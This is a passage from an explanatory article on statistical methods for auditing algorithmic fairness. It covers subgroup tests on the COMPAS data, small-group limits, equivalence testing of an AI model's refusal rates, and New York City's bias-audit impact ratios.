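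The guarantee assumes a large sample of independent records. In simulations with a target of 90%, the rescaled limits all held in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% of trials with 1,600.

Cherian and Candès also *flag* groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a p-value for each group, so that on average at most 10% of the flags are false. Their proof allows overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no, such as whether an AI system refuses a request. They tested this on COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, using records of 6,781 people. They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were labeled "high-risk" at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had reported such a gap for African-American defendants. They flagged the younger African-American groups and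 nearly every other group under 25, so age seems to be a large part of the problem.

An auditor who publishes only some of the flags loses this guarantee. Goeman and Solari explain that the expected share of false findings can be higher in a selection than in the full list. An auditor who picks out the three most newsworthy groups, for example, should use simultaneous limits or closed testing instead.

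*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) avoids resampling. Its method calculates how unequal the records' weights must be for the disparity to equal a proposed value. If even the most equal weights that achieve this are very unequal, the value is implausible. In large samples, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives p-values and confidence regions. In one simulation with 2,000 records and two groups, the 95% regions contained the true disparities 94.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the unscaled bootstrap. The fastest version also took a tiny fraction of the computing time. However, the proof for the flags covers only groups that don't overlap.

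They also used COMPAS, but measured the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend. This share was between 2.2 and 5.5 percentage points higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, with 90% confidence. With a tolerance of one percentage point, they flagged African-American men under 25 as having a higher share than Caucasians overall. They also flagged women under 25 and Caucasians over 45 as having a lower share than average. A higher share means the label is more reliable for that group, so these flags measure something different from Cherian and Candès's count of wrongly labelled people. The choice of outcome can therefore change which groups an audit flags.

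An auditor who has a fixed list of fairly large groups and wants to know which ones differ, and by how much, can use simultaneous confidence limits and does not need a separate global test. If the limits for any group exclude zero, the auditor can also reject the global hypothesis at the same false-alarm rate. However, the auditor loses the quadratic test's power to detect many small differences, as in the example with three deviations of 1.8.

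### Small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) chooses a test based on the group's size. If there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable outcomes both inside and outside the group, it uses a test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts from a flat prior that treats all possible rates as equally likely and updates it with the data. The Bayesian test reports a difference if the central 95% of the resulting distribution excludes zero.

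The size-adaptive test was compared with a fixed rule that reports any gap above 10 percentage points. Across 20 random divisions of the COMPAS data, the fixed rule reported a violation for one small group about half the time, while the size-adaptive test consistently found too little evidence to report one. In a large group from a census data set, the size-adaptive test detected a gap that the fixed rule did not report, although an auditor who considers gaps below 10 points unimportant would also ignore it.

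The procedure has no correction for testing many groups. In a group of 50 users with a true refusal rate of 4%, the Bayesian test reports a difference at five or more refusals, which happens by chance 4.9% of the time. Across 960 such groups, that would be about 47 false alarms. The auditor would need to add a correction, which would leave even less power in each group.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how small a group can be before no result would be significant. If a system rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can show that the system disadvantages it. Ferrara (2026) calls such limits the resolution limit of fairness in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Refusals are rare, so a few of them can reveal a disadvantage even in a tiny group. But a group needs at least 91 users and no refusals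 before an exact test can show that the assistant refuses it *less* than 4% of the time.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a group has 200 users, the benchmark refusal rate is 5%, and the auditor uses an exact test at the 5% level. The assistant would refuse 10 of these users on average if it treated them like everyone else, and the test detects an excess if there are 17 or more refusals. If the group's true refusal rate were 10%, there would be at least 17 refusals about 80% of the time. The smallest excess this audit could reliably detect is therefore about 5 percentage points, which would double the benchmark rate.

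A group with a true refusal rate of 8% would pass 57% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the test needs 21 refusals to reject, and the smallest rate it can reliably detect rises to about 12%. Even if the auditor counted exactly 10 refusals, a 95% confidence interval would run from 2.4% to 9.0%.

Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever their test fails to reject exact equality. A company could earn that certificate by giving the auditor only a small log. Cherian and Candès are more careful and certify a group only when the data rule out a disparity larger than the tolerance.

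Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness measure shouldn't discourage people from collecting data. Passing a system because the test didn't reject does discourage it, because every additional record makes a difference easier to detect. An auditor who reports a pass should at least state the smallest difference the audit could have detected in each group.

### Testing against a tolerance

To show that a group's rate is close enough to the benchmark, the auditor has to reverse the null hypothesis. An *equivalence test* starts from the presumption that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance τ, in one direction or the other. This is the pessimist's presumption that Himmelreich and colleagues describe. The auditor rejects it at the 5% level if

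−τ < observed difference − 1.645 × SE and observed difference + 1.645 × SE < τ

where SE is the standard error. In other words, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely within the tolerance.

For the Portuguese speakers, the observed difference was 1.05 percentage points with a standard error of 0.45, so the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.8. The auditor's conclusion depends on the tolerance.

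| Tolerance | Position of the interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | entirely above the tolerance | the difference is too large |
| 1 point | on both sides of the tolerance | undecided |
| 2 points | entirely within the tolerance | the difference is small enough |

The ordinary test rejected equality for these users (p = 0.01). With a tolerance of 2 points, both results are right, because the difference is probably real and also acceptable. The undecided result with a tolerance of 1 point is also useful, since it shows that the auditor needs more data. The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

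Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. In the group of 200 users, the standard error is 1.5 points, so even an observed difference of zero would show only that the true difference is below about 2.5 points. If the assistant treats the group like everyone else, the auditor would need about 3,000 users from the group for an 80% chance of showing that the group's rate is at most one point too high. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, their method certified 15% of the eligible groups with 100 records and 71% with 1,600.

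An auditor who certifies a list of groups only if every group passes doesn't have to correct for multiple tests. If any group exceeds the tolerance, the auditor can falsely certify the list only if that group's own test is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. But if 20 independent groups each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is about 1%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 7,300 users per group. An auditor who instead certifies whichever groups pass does need a correction, because each group that exceeds the tolerance is then another chance of a false certificate.

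This approach, like the two opposed null hypotheses of Zhou and colleagues, distinguishes the absence of a finding from a positive result. An auditor can't make that distinction from a global test of exact equality, however large the p-value is.

### Rules that require figures for named groups

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), employers can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (September 2026) still treats the law as current.

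The audit has to include selection rates and *impact ratios* by sex, race and ethnicity, according to AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an entry in an archive of AI regulations. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

A global p-value can't replace these figures, because nobody can calculate the ratio from the p-value alone. The p-value for this gap would be 0.29 with 50 men and 50 women and 0.0009 with 500 of each, but the ratio is 0.75 either way. An auditor could publish a global test alongside the required ratios to help readers judge whether the differences are due to chance.

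Impact ratios also have weaknesses. A commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objects that the proposed audit equates bias with differences between groups and ignores whether the tool's scores are valid. A global test has the same limitation unless its model accounts for legitimate reasons for a difference.

The ratio also depends heavily on whether the auditor counts answers or refusals. The assistant answers 95% of requests from Portuguese speakers and 96.1% of requests from everyone else, a ratio of 0.99. Its refusal rates are 5% and 3.9%, a ratio of 1.27. The four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the auditor applied it to answer rates, the assistant could refuse 23% of a group's requests without triggering a warning. Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, so it wouldn't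 apply to an ordinary assistant's refusals.

Ajarra and Basu also list the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act as sources of requirements for auditing, transparency and risk management. They don't mention a set list of group figures like New York's. Himmelreich and colleagues cite a recital of the AI Act that encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods but doesn't require a particular statistic. An auditor working under either act would need to check what the regulator expects for the system before relying on a global test.
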